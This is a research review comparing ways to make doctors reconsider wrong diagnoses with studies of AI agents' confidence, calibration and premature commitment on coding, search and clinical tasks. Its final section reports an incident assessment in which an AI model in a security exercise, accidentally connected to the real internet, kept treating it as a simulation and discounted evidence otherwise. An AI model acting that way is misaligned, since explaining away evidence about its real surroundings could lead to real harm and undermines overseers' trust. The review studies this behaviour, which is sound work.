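When a wrong diagnosis causes no visible trouble, the doctor needs some other reason to reconsider it. Researchers have tried telling doctors to be careful, having them review the case again, giving them checklists, teaching them about biases, giving them feedback on earlier cases and showing them other possible diagnoses. Most of these trials measured accuracy and fewer measured confidence, so we know more about whether the methods correct errors than about whether they make doctors doubt the diagnoses that are wrong.

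On average, these tools improve diagnostic accuracy slightly. The meta-analysis *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) combined 29 controlled experiments involving 2,732 medical students and professionals. The results varied considerably, partly because three of the studies had trained participants with the tool beforehand. Without those three, the tools improved accuracy by a Hedges' g of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29), which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If that standard deviation is 20 percentage points, a g of 0.20 means, for example, 64 correct diagnoses in 100 instead of 60. The researchers found no factor that made the benefit significantly larger, so only individual trials can give a reason to prefer one method.

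### Being careful and looking again

General advice to slow down has a poor record. *Think Twice*, by Mamede, Hautz and colleagues, describes an experiment in which doctors told to be careful and reflective were no more accurate than doctors told to be as quick as possible. In another experiment, doctors who summarised the case and listed alternatives before deciding did no better than doctors who gave the first plausible diagnosis.

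Mamede and colleagues think these instructions failed because they came before the doctor had a diagnosis to check. Doctors might be more likely to look for mistakes if asked to revisit a diagnosis they had already made. The researchers tested this on 167 physicians who had just taken the Swiss specialist exam in internal medicine. The physicians quickly diagnosed eight difficult written cases. After each diagnosis, they saw the case again, followed one of four randomly assigned instructions, and gave a final diagnosis. The scores below run from 0 to 1, with half a point for a partly correct diagnosis.

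| Instruction for the second look | First diagnosis | Final diagnosis | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| List findings that support the first diagnosis | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| List findings against it | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| List both | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.26 overall, with about two minutes' extra work per case. The differences between the four groups weren't statistically significant. Physicians who looked for supporting evidence improved at least as much as those who looked for contrary evidence, although Mamede and colleagues had expected the search for contrary evidence to be especially useful. Rereading the facts may matter more than which kind of evidence the doctor is told to look for. The trial had no group that kept its first diagnosis without seeing the case again, and the instruction to work quickly may have led to some errors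 that were easy to fix.

In practice, doctors have to decide for themselves which diagnoses to revisit, so Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues left that choice to the participants in their trial. Medical residents diagnosed 16 cases, then could reflect on each one and revise their answer. *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors* concluded, in its subtitle, that "Taking a Second Look is Not Enough". The benefit of this kind of reflection depends on whether doctors can pick out their own errors, which is the ability this report examines.

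### Comparing diagnoses in writing

Mamede has also studied a longer procedure called deliberate reflection. The doctor gives a first diagnosis, then lists the findings for and against it. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* explains that the findings against it should include symptoms the doctor would expect with that disease but the patient doesn't have. The doctor then supposes that the first diagnosis is wrong, names some alternatives, and lists the findings for and against each before making a final choice.

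According to Mamede and colleagues, earlier studies of this procedure with similar participants found relative gains in accuracy of 40% or more on complex cases, for example from 0.30 to 0.42. The procedure took five to seven minutes per case.

Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, also measured confidence. They showed 61 final-year medical students in Brazil 12 photographs of skin conditions. The students had 30 seconds to give a diagnosis and rate their confidence. For the next three and a half minutes, 33 of them worked through the reflection procedure while the other 28 looked for medical terms in a word puzzle. Then everyone gave a final diagnosis and a new confidence rating.

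The students who reflected got 49.7% of their final diagnoses right, compared with 38.4% in the puzzle group. About half of this difference existed before anyone reflected, since the groups' first diagnoses were 46.0% and 40.5% correct. The reflection group then gained about 4 percentage points, while the puzzle group lost about 2. The researchers assigned students by clinical rotation rather than at random, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

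Reflection had no significant effect on confidence or calibration. On the six hardest photographs, students who had reflected were right 23% of the time, but their average confidence was 59%. They had spent several minutes writing down evidence against their own diagnoses, but were about as overconfident as the students who had done a puzzle.

*Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) reports another trial in which the procedure didn't improve accuracy. The researchers gave 186 students four written cases. A control group wrote down a first impression. The others were asked to fill in a reflection table with either two or six alternatives to their first diagnosis, though those asked for six thought of only about three.

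| | First diagnosis correct | Final diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| First impression only | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Two alternatives | 49% | 42% | 70% |
| Six alternatives | 45% | 41% | 72% |

The differences in final accuracy could be due to chance. Judging by the last column, students wrote down the correct diagnosis and then chose another in nearly three cases out of ten. Students changed 70 diagnoses, 30 from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong, and their confidence stayed about the same.

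### Why specific questions might help, and why knowledge limits them

A doctor asked "are you sure?" can answer from a feeling of confidence, which may have grown with every neutral test result. To answer "which findings don't fit?", the doctor has to go back to the patient's record. For the woman with tuberculosis, the answer would have included her weight loss and the lack of swelling in her legs. Naming a rival diagnosis and listing the evidence for it should also help doctors who tend to underrate such evidence. Asking an AI agent to find the bug in its work, instead of asking whether the work is correct, applies the same idea.

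Mamede and colleagues argue that reflection works mainly by making doctors recognise findings they had overlooked or misread. They cite research in which reflection improved diagnoses only when doctors could go back to the case. If they are right, feeling more doubtful does little to help a doctor who can't re-examine the evidence.

The evidence for specific questions is still largely indirect. The large gains from the full procedure come from separate studies, and the one direct comparison covered here, *Think Twice*, found no significant advantage for any instruction. Mamede and colleagues suggest that their instructions were too brief, since they didn't require physicians to name alternatives or examine each one. But the students in the trial by Lambe and colleagues did both and didn't benefit.

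Knowledge probably explains part of this. To benefit from a list of alternatives, a doctor has to know which findings separate one disease from another. Students who list the right diagnosis without knowing this can easily reject it. In the dermatology trial, students who reflected did much better than the puzzle group on the six easier photographs (77% correct against 60%), but the difference on the harder ones (23% against 17%) could have been due to chance. Reflection seems to have helped these students most with diseases they already partly knew, since it can't supply knowledge a student never learned.

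### Checklists and lessons about bias

Checklists allow a more direct comparison of knowledge with self-criticism, because some contain medical facts and others contain advice about thinking. *Content-Specific Checklists*, from the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, summarises a 2013 experiment in which Shimizu and colleagues tested two checklists on medical students, one of possible diagnoses and one of general steps for avoiding bias. Compared with intuitive diagnosis, the list of diagnoses significantly improved accuracy, particularly on difficult cases, while the steps for avoiding bias had no significant effect.

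Training doctors to recognise biases seems to do no better. Norman, Monteiro and colleagues (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, reviewed the research and concluded that such training doesn't reduce errors, whereas helping doctors reorganise their knowledge has small but consistent benefits. Mamede, who has run trials of reflection, is a co-author of the review.

Training against bias looks more effective outside medicine. Tangen, Saeri and colleagues reviewed 54 randomised trials of such training in educational settings and found a small average benefit (g = 0.26). But these trials mostly measured whether people committed a bias, whereas medical trials measure whether the diagnosis is right. A student could learn to avoid anchoring in an exercise designed to reveal it and still not know what else the patient might have. Doctors may also struggle to apply the training,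 because even specialists in diagnostic error hardly agreed on which biases a written case contained.

In one trial, learning how to question a diagnosis didn't make residents do it more. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* had residents learn a reflection procedure by explaining it on video, as if to teach it. In 11 of the 17 videos analysed, they described the procedure perfectly. On a later test, the trained residents were no more accurate than a control group and no more or less confident, and they listed no larger a share of contradictory findings.

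### Feedback on difficult cases

If doctors judge themselves badly because they rarely find out whether they were right, telling them should help. Feedback helped the Dutch interns who read chest X-rays. Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, tested it with harder material. They gave 69 residents in general practice 12 written cases and asked for a diagnosis and a confidence rating from 1 to 9. After each case, half of the residents saw the correct diagnosis next to their own, while the others went straight to the next case.

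Both groups got a little over 40% of the cases right. Feedback didn't significantly improve calibration.

| Average confidence | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Difference | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Feedback lowered residents' confidence mostly in the diagnoses they had got right. The gap in confidence between right and wrong diagnoses narrowed by about a third, so if anything residents got worse at telling them apart. Kuhn and colleagues split the cases this way only after seeing the main result, and they didn't test the change in the gap, so this needs repeating. But it fits their explanation that residents who saw their own mistakes became more cautious about everything.

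Kuhn and colleagues describe an earlier study by Nederhand and colleagues in which feedback on easy cases succeeded, and the same explanation could account for that result. People who keep hearing that they were right can become more confident about every diagnosis, and on easy cases that confidence will match their accuracy. They would look better calibrated without having learned to tell a sound diagnosis from a mistaken one.

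Doctors might learn more from feedback that explains the right answer. Residents in Kuhn's trial saw the answer but not the reasons for it, and the X-ray interns improved most when they also got an explanation.

### Suggesting diagnoses before the doctor has one

Every method so far tries to make doctors reconsider a diagnosis they already hold or be more wary of forming one. Olga Kostopoulou, whose experiments measured how GPs distort neutral evidence, has instead tried showing GPs alternative diagnoses before they favour one. One reason to do this early, according to *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, is that doctors are less likely to detect a disease they think of late, even when they receive information that supports it.

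In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) asked 297 GPs to diagnose nine simulated patients online. The GPs read a short description of each patient, who had chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness, then asked for more information. One group worked without help. The second group, before asking anything, saw a list of possible diagnoses, 17 on average, which stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds. The third group gave a diagnosis, then saw the diagnoses that their questions hadn't yet ruled out. This group could then ask more questions and change their answer.

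| | Correct diagnoses | Odds of being correct, compared with no list |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 63% | |
| List before any questions | 69% | 1.31 (95% CI 1.03 to 1.66) |
| List after a first diagnosis | 65% | 1.10 (95% CI 0.88 to 1.37) |

The early list produced about one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 patients. GPs who saw it didn't ask noticeably more questions, so they may have asked different ones or interpreted the answers more fairly. The late list had no clear effect, which suggests that alternatives are more useful before the doctor has a diagnosis to defend. This conclusion is tentative because the researchers compared each list with no list, not with the other list, and the two lists differed in content as well as timing. Late advice can sometimes help. In an older study that the researchers cite, internists' accuracy rose from 46% to 51% after they consulted a diagnostic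 program.

Kostopoulou and a different team then tested the idea in person (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017, *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*). Thirty-four GPs each saw six patients, played by actors, while using their usual record system. On another day, they saw six more while using software that listed possible diagnoses as soon as they entered the patient's complaint. They got 49.5% of diagnoses right without the list and 58.3% with it. The GPs always used the software second, so practice could have helped, but they didn't improve noticeably within either session.

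GPs' average certainty rose from 7.6 to 8.0 out of 10 with the list, so it didn't work by making them doubtful. If those ratings are read as percentages, the GPs went from about 27 points too confident to about 22. Their calibration improved a little because their accuracy rose more than their confidence.

Both trials tested the list under more favourable conditions than ordinary practice. In the online trial, the list always contained the correct diagnosis. In all nine cases, that diagnosis was less common than its main competitor, so a reminder of rarer diseases was bound to look useful. The common explanation is usually right for ordinary patients, and the same reminder would sometimes tempt a GP away from it. The content of a suggestion matters as much as its timing. Participants in the emergency simulation also heard a suggestion early, but it was a single wrong diagnosis, and many adopted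 it.

The early list has the advantage of appearing automatically. Kostopoulou and colleagues describe a hospital trial of a program called Isabel, which doctors had to choose to consult. Junior doctors sought and read its advice about 2% of the time.

### A second opinion from an AI model

A second opinion can supply knowledge and a fresh view. Human second opinions have a mixed record in finding errors in pathology and X-ray images, according to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*. However, extra independent readings of mammograms modestly increased the number of breast cancers found. Language models now make second opinions cheap enough to offer on any case.

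Giving doctors access to a good model doesn't guarantee that they'll perform much better. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with ordinary resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test why they gained so little.

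In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) set up a version of GPT-4 to give its own assessment, list where it agreed and disagreed with the physician, and comment on both views. Of the 70 physicians who took part, some saw the AI's opinion before answering. Others answered first using ordinary resources, then pasted their answers into the system and had to decide whether to revise them. The scores covered the physicians' reasoning, final diagnosis and proposed next steps.

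| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the AI's opinion | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% (90% in the paper's abstract) |

The two orders didn't differ significantly overall. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9% better, which fits Kostopoulou's results on timing. We would also expect this if physicians simply followed an adviser that was usually right.

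The second-opinion group is the better test of reconsidering, because those physicians had already committed to an answer. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps went up in 52 cases, went down in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Lambe's students, who had only their own knowledge, made slightly more changes for the worse than for the better. The tasks and scoring were very different, but the contrast again suggests that people reconsider well when they have new information. Part of the physicians' gain may have come from the second look itself, since no group revised its answers without the AI.

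The AI's second opinion wasn't fully independent. Everett and colleagues told the model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced it anyway. A doctor or model reviewing a case can anchor on the first diagnosis after seeing it.

Physicians can also trust the AI too much. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from September 2026, reported a sign of overreliance among physicians who received AI suggestions while they were still questioning the patient. If doctors accept suggestions without checking them, they replace their own unexamined first diagnosis with the AI's.

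### What reconsidering costs

The most obvious drawback is time. Deliberate reflection takes five to seven minutes, at least half of a ten-minute appointment in Kostopoulou's simulated surgery, and Mamede and colleagues accept that it is too slow for real settings. The two-minute second look is more practical. Consultations with the early list lasted 14.4 minutes on average instead of 13.7, and GPs ordered 2.8 tests per patient instead of 2.5. Neither increase was statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out an extra test for every patient.

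Doubting a correct diagnosis is also harmful. Kuhn and colleagues warn that underconfident doctors may order unnecessary tests. Some will also abandon the right answer, which is a bigger problem when doctors' first diagnoses are more often right.

Suppose a prompt leads doctors to correct 10% of their wrong diagnoses and abandon 2% of their right ones. If they first get 22 of 100 difficult cases right, roughly the level in *Think Twice*, the prompt corrects about eight errors and creates fewer than one. If they first get 90 of 100 ordinary cases right, it corrects one error and creates about two. Real doctors might abandon fewer correct diagnoses on easy cases, where the right answer is more obvious. Still, a method that works on difficult vignettes could do nothing for ordinary patients, or make their diagnoses slightly worse.

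Hospitals could reduce these drawbacks by prompting doctors only when they feel unsure, since the internists in Friedman's study were wrong more often when they felt unsure. But doctors would then get no prompt when they felt sure of a wrong diagnosis.

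## Whether AI agents can tell that a task is going wrong

An AI agent that asks for help only when its confidence drops would also miss the errors it makes while confident. Researchers can test an agent's confidence more thoroughly than a doctor's, because they can ask the agent to rate its confidence at every step, run the same task ten times from the start, and hide the agent's earlier answer from it.

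### Confidence before, during and after a coding task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tracked AI models' confidence on 100 programming tasks, most of which required changes to several files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025, attempted the tasks. A separate copy of each model estimated the chance of success at different points.

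Before the work, this copy could read the existing code but not change or run it. During the work, it saw everything the agent had done so far. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch (the proposed change to the code) but not the work that led to it. In a final version, it was instructed to look for bugs in the patch before giving an estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
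| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

All three models were badly overconfident about finished patches. Gemini estimated a 77% chance of success on average, but it had solved only 22% of the tasks. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed runs were at least 70%, while only 11% of the estimates for successful runs were below 30%. The size of the gap between estimated and actual success may soon be out of date, because a newer model that solves more of these tasks would have a smaller gap even if it were no better at judging its own work.

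Estimates made during the work did little to distinguish successful runs from failed ones. On average, the two groups stayed within 5 percentage points of each other throughout. Most runs failed, and confidence fell as they went on, which resembles accumulating doubt, but it fell almost as much in the runs that succeeded. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones, whereas a useful warning signal would require a larger drop in the failed runs.

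GPT's results show why the average can mislead. Between the first and last checkpoints, GPT became better calibrated but no better at telling which runs would fail. Its overconfidence fell from 32 points to 12 and its expected calibration error fell from 0.32 to 0.19, but its AUROC was 0.53 at both checkpoints, barely above chance. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, while Claude's fell from 0.62 to 0.52. One possible reason for the general loss of confidence is that half-finished work looks unfinished whether or not it is going well.

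Most of the doubt then disappeared. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success was 17% near the end of the work and 61% for the finished patch. The copy that reviewed the patch hadn't seen the false starts, much as the day team treating the woman with tuberculosis received a diagnosis of heart failure without the uncertainty behind it.

Seeing the patch may have made the estimates less informative. From before the work to after it, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT, from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude and from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini. In one task, the estimate rose from 45% to 82% after the model saw a plausible patch, which then failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the models anchor on a solution that looks reasonable. However, none of the AUROC differences is statistically significant, and the 95% confidence intervals are wide (for GPT, 0.50 to 0.75 before and 0.46 to 0.70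 after).

### A uniform drop or better discrimination

The instruction to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. It could have done so in two very different ways.

Suppose a model estimates an 80% chance that each of four patches works, but only two do. If a new prompt lowers every estimate to 50%, the estimates become perfectly calibrated on average but still don't distinguish the working patches from the broken ones. If the prompt instead lowers the estimates to 70% for the working patches and 30% for the broken ones, the average is again 50%, but a reviewer now knows which patches to check.

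The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT's estimates almost uniformly, by 11 points for patches that worked and 12 for patches that didn't, and its AUROC didn't improve. Rescaling the ordinary estimates with a standard statistical formula gave much better calibration than the prompt did, so the prompt had no advantage over rescaling for GPT.

The other two models seem to have gained some real information. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points for working patches and 16 for failed ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. Claude's AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, and Gemini's from 0.51 to 0.57. In one case, an ordinary review gave 85% to a one-line patch that turned out to fail. The bug-finding review found that a later part of the program would drop the new field anyway, and gave the patch 25%.

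We would expect this if a specific question makes the reviewer re-examine the evidence, as researchers hope deliberate reflection does for doctors. But the support for this is weak. The larger drops for failed patches could be due to chance (p = 0.09 for Claude and 0.18 for Gemini), and the confidence intervals for Claude's two AUROCs, 0.42 to 0.67 and 0.51 to 0.76, overlap heavily. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, the experiment is large enough to show that the models are very overconfident, but too small to detect a slight improvement in how well they distinguish successful patches from failed ones. The bug-finding review also cost more than twice as much.

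### Confidence that becomes useful at the end

Agents are better at judging some other kinds of work. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five models from 2025 and 2026, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, difficult research questions and a search engine. The agents rated their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. The final ratings had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the faculty internists in Friedman's study, though the tasks are too different for a fair comparison.

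But this information arrives late. Halfway through a task, none of the signals the researchers tried had an average AUROC above 0.60. These included the agents' stated confidence and several measures based on the probabilities the models assigned to their own words. Even 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70. Combining five signals in a statistical model didn't help.

Li and colleagues think the main reason is that agents keep changing direction. In one run, an agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it tried different combinations of clues, then rose to 95% when it found a promising candidate. The answer was right, so a rule that stopped the agent when its confidence fell would have ended a successful run.

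On the hardest set of web-search questions, 87% of runs included at least one explicit change of direction, with an average of 8.5 per run. The correlations between confidence and the outcome were below 0.15 before the last change and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. This fits the explanation, but steps after the last change also tend to be near the end of the run, when the agent has more evidence anyway.

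Low AUROCs midway through a run therefore don't prove that an agent has missed its own mistakes. The agent may not have made the decisive mistake yet, or it may still recover from one. Its accumulating doubt should reflect its real chance of success, which halfway through a search may be much the same whether the run ends well or badly.

The good result at the end probably also depends on the task. An agent can check a candidate headmaster against every clue in the question, but a patch can look right and still fail tests the agent hasn't seen. Agents, like doctors, may judge their own work best when they have something definite to check it against.

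### What a simple step counter can do

Long runs often fail, so an agent whose confidence only fell with each step could appear to sense that a task was going wrong. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested for this with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence late in the runs.

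*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) found the same problem in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. In three simulated environments, the model's confidence at each step predicted success with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output reached between 0.79 and 0.86. Training the model on the outcomes of whole runs raised the AUROC of its confidence to between 0.68 and 0.85, so weak self-assessment isn't a fixed property of such models.

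### Agents that have settled

If a model's stated confidence is unreliable, its internal activity might reveal more. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for signs of early commitment inside Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model. They ran the model ten times on each of 100 questions that required it to search for and combine facts, with some randomness in the output.

Their measure works as follows.

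1. At the fourth step of each run, they record the model's hidden state, a list of 8,192 numbers that represents what the model has processed so far.
2. They compare these lists for every pair of runs on the same question, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.
3. They average over all the pairs, of which ten runs give 45. A high average means that the runs have reached a similar internal state.
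4. When the runs are over, they measure how much the number of steps varied, as the standard deviation divided by the mean.

Questions with more similar hidden states had less variable runs, with a correlation of −0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.51 to −0.16). This accounts for about 12% of the differences between questions. The correlation was stronger in Qwen 2.5 72B (−0.65) and about the same in Phi-3 Medium (−0.36), both also from 2024.

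The hidden states can therefore indicate that an agent has settled into a stable course, but not whether that course is right. On the 62 questions that the agent answered correctly in at least eight of the ten runs, the average similarity was 0.90. On 21 others, where it was nearly always wrong and mostly gave the same wrong answer, the average was 0.93. The two groups' similarity scores overlapped, and the difference between the averages could be due to chance. Attempts to predict from the hidden states whether a single run would be correct did no better than about chance.

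Much of the similarity came from the runs' shared evidence. Overlap in the texts they retrieved (−0.63) predicted stable behaviour better than the hidden states did, and once the researchers controlled for it, the hidden states added almost nothing to the prediction. Ten doctors who read the same misleading handover note might agree in the same way. The link was also absent on the harder half of the questions (−0.02), where a warning would be most useful.

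Mehta and Datta also told the agent, partway through, to commit to a strategy. Its behaviour became 28% less variable than with a filler text of the same length, but its accuracy didn't change significantly. They call commitment premature only if it shuts out evidence that would have changed the agent's course. They compared separate runs and never observed an agent rejecting such evidence, so their experiment doesn't show how often this happens.

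### Holding on to an answer and giving way to criticism

An agent's earlier conclusions usually remain in its context, the text it reads before each new step. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects whether a model reconsiders. They let a model answer a question, recorded its confidence, and then asked again with the first answer either visible or hidden, a procedure that is impossible with people.

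In the main experiments, Gemma 3 12B, a model from 2025, chose which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. It then received advice that supposedly came from another model with a stated accuracy, and gave a final answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or contained no information.

Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden but only 13.1% of the time when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when the advice was uninformative. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, although it had learned nothing new. The effect vanished when the researchers said that the visible answer came from a different model. Gemma seems to favour an answer because it gave that answer itself, which differs from anchoring on whatever number or name comes first.

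Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. With its first answer hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, on average. Supportive advice moved it only about 10% too far. Suppose a model is 80% sure of one of two answers, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other. The model's confidence should fall to 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%, so it should keep its answer. A drop 2.6 times as large would take its confidence to about 37%, and it would switch.

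The two biases partly cancel when the first answer is visible and the advice disagrees. Gemma then changed its answer 39% of the time, compared with 85% when the first answer was hidden. GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from 2024, also held on to visible answers, and GPT-4o overreacted to disagreement too. (The researchers couldn't measure this in o1-preview, because they had no access to its internal probabilities.)

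The GPs in Kostopoulou's experiments had the opposite problem: they gave too little weight to findings that supported the rival diagnosis. But the GPs had to interpret those findings, which is different from hearing an adviser openly disagree. An agent could well play down an awkward search result, as those GPs might, and still give in too easily when a user objects. Its change of mind would then depend more on who had objected than on the evidence.

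### Clinical cases one finding at a time

Tests that give language models clinical cases in stages are more comparable to the studies of doctors. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) let models request one piece of information at a time before giving a diagnosis. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from late 2025, was given the case of a patient with fever, a cough and increasing fatigue. It diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia at the first step, without requesting any tests. The patient had acute leukaemia, which a blood count would have pointed to. The answer looked competent because the treatment it proposed was reasonable for sepsis.

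Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, measured how common such early answers are. They split 1,050 published case reports into single findings, about 26 per case, and revealed them to a model in order. After each finding, the model could wait or choose one of ten diagnoses, which ended the case. Three other AI models had marked the point where the findings first ruled out every alternative, and the researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed.

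Some of the nine models also had a thinking mode, in which they could reason at length before responding. Four of them show the range of results.

| Model | Answered too early | Answered too early, with thinking | Correct, of cases answered | Correct, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 99% | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 35% | 100% | 59% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 25% | 97% | 71% | 29% |
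| Qwen3.8-27B (August 2026) | 37% | 94% | 73% | 37% |

Qwen3-8B did about as well as random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time with ten options. More surprisingly, the seven models tested with thinking almost always answered early when they used it, and their calibration got worse. Extra reasoning can make a diagnosis seem convincing on very few facts, though the experiment doesn't establish that this caused the early answers or the worse calibration.

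Lack of medical knowledge doesn't explain the early answers. In the runs that reached the point of sufficient evidence, the models gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 70% to 86%. When Feng and colleagues reran the cases a model had answered too early and blocked any answer until the evidence was sufficient, accuracy rose by 30 to 48 percentage points. No real system could do exactly this, because it would have to know in advance when the evidence was sufficient.

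Reordering the findings that came before the sufficient point changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. Accuracy was up to 27 points lower when an early finding was strongly rather than weakly misleading, and the extra belief in the wrong diagnosis persisted after all the other findings had arrived. Many of the GPs whom Kostopoulou and colleagues steered towards one diagnosis similarly held on to it.

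Some models instead waited too long. Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, answered too early in only 11% of cases but gave no answer in 60%, so it got just 34% of all cases right.

Feng and colleagues didn't give the cases to doctors, so we can't conclude that models settle on a diagnosis earlier than doctors do. Their standard is also stricter than medicine requires. A doctor who suspects sepsis should start treatment long before ruling out nine other diseases. However, the doctor can revise the diagnosis later, which these models couldn't do.

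Models also often answer multiple-choice questions that have no correct option. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from 500 medical exam questions. Five leading models still chose a wrong option in 55% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. Safety-focused instructions reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them. Some of the errors may come from following the exam format, which implies that one option is right. The models did better on 861 open-ended health questions, which are less artificial, giving inappropriate answers to an average of 30%.

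### Knowing and then answering anyway

An agent can also have a justified doubt and not act on it. In *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how accurately models assess their own strengths, models whose self-assessments were better than chance still failed to act on them in 56% of cases involving their weak subjects.

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 from 2026, on questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. The models could give a forecast, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. They gave a forecast 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, and 54% of the time when they also saw a professional-looking panel of market indicators. Yet their stated probabilities moved only from an average of 4.7 points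 away from 50% to 7.7 points away.

The panel made the models more likely to give a forecast even when its numbers were false. In a related test, they gave one 37.6% of the time with real indicators, 36.8% when every number was invented, and 24.5% with a sparser panel. In another version, forecasts became more common as the number of indicators rose from none to seven. Doctors also grow more confident when given extra details that have no diagnostic value.

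The models could recognise the problem when prompted to consider it. When told to decide first whether the question was answerable, they called it unpredictable 90% of the time with the full panel, and almost never gave a forecast after saying so. Instructions to be "thorough and diligent" had much less effect. The models answered 99.9% of questions correctly when the panel contained the answer, so they understood its contents.

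The result is less dramatic than it sounds, for two reasons. A forecast of 52% is barely a prediction, and if we count only forecasts at least 15 points from 50%, the rate with the full panel drops from 54% to 7.5%. The effect also varied between models. In the test with invented numbers, it came mainly from three Claude models. Three other models nearly always gave a forecast, and four never did, though one of those four mostly produced unreadable output.

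The stated probabilities were modest but inaccurate. When the models gave a rise a probability of 55% to 65%, it happened only 35% of the time. This may reflect the market more than the models, because the test had just 40 cases and the models mostly made the same forecasts. Either way, an overseer who checked only whether the probabilities stayed close to 50% would have missed the change in the models' behavior.

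### Evidence explained away

The clearest recent example of an agent discounting evidence comes from real incidents, which Anthropic examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its models were taking part in security exercises whose instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

Claude Mythos 5, a 2026 model, kept describing its surroundings as a simulation over a run of about 1,900 actions. To test whether it could recognise evidence that the system was real, Anthropic showed each result from the run, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model clearly said that a result pointed to a real system after only about 1 in every 100 actions.

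This is nearly the method Kostopoulou and colleagues used to measure information distortion in GPs. The comparison isn't perfect, because the model had a good reason to expect a simulation. But even a well-founded expectation should change given enough evidence. If an agent starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, ten independent results that are each twice as likely on the real internet should leave it about 91% sure that it isn't.

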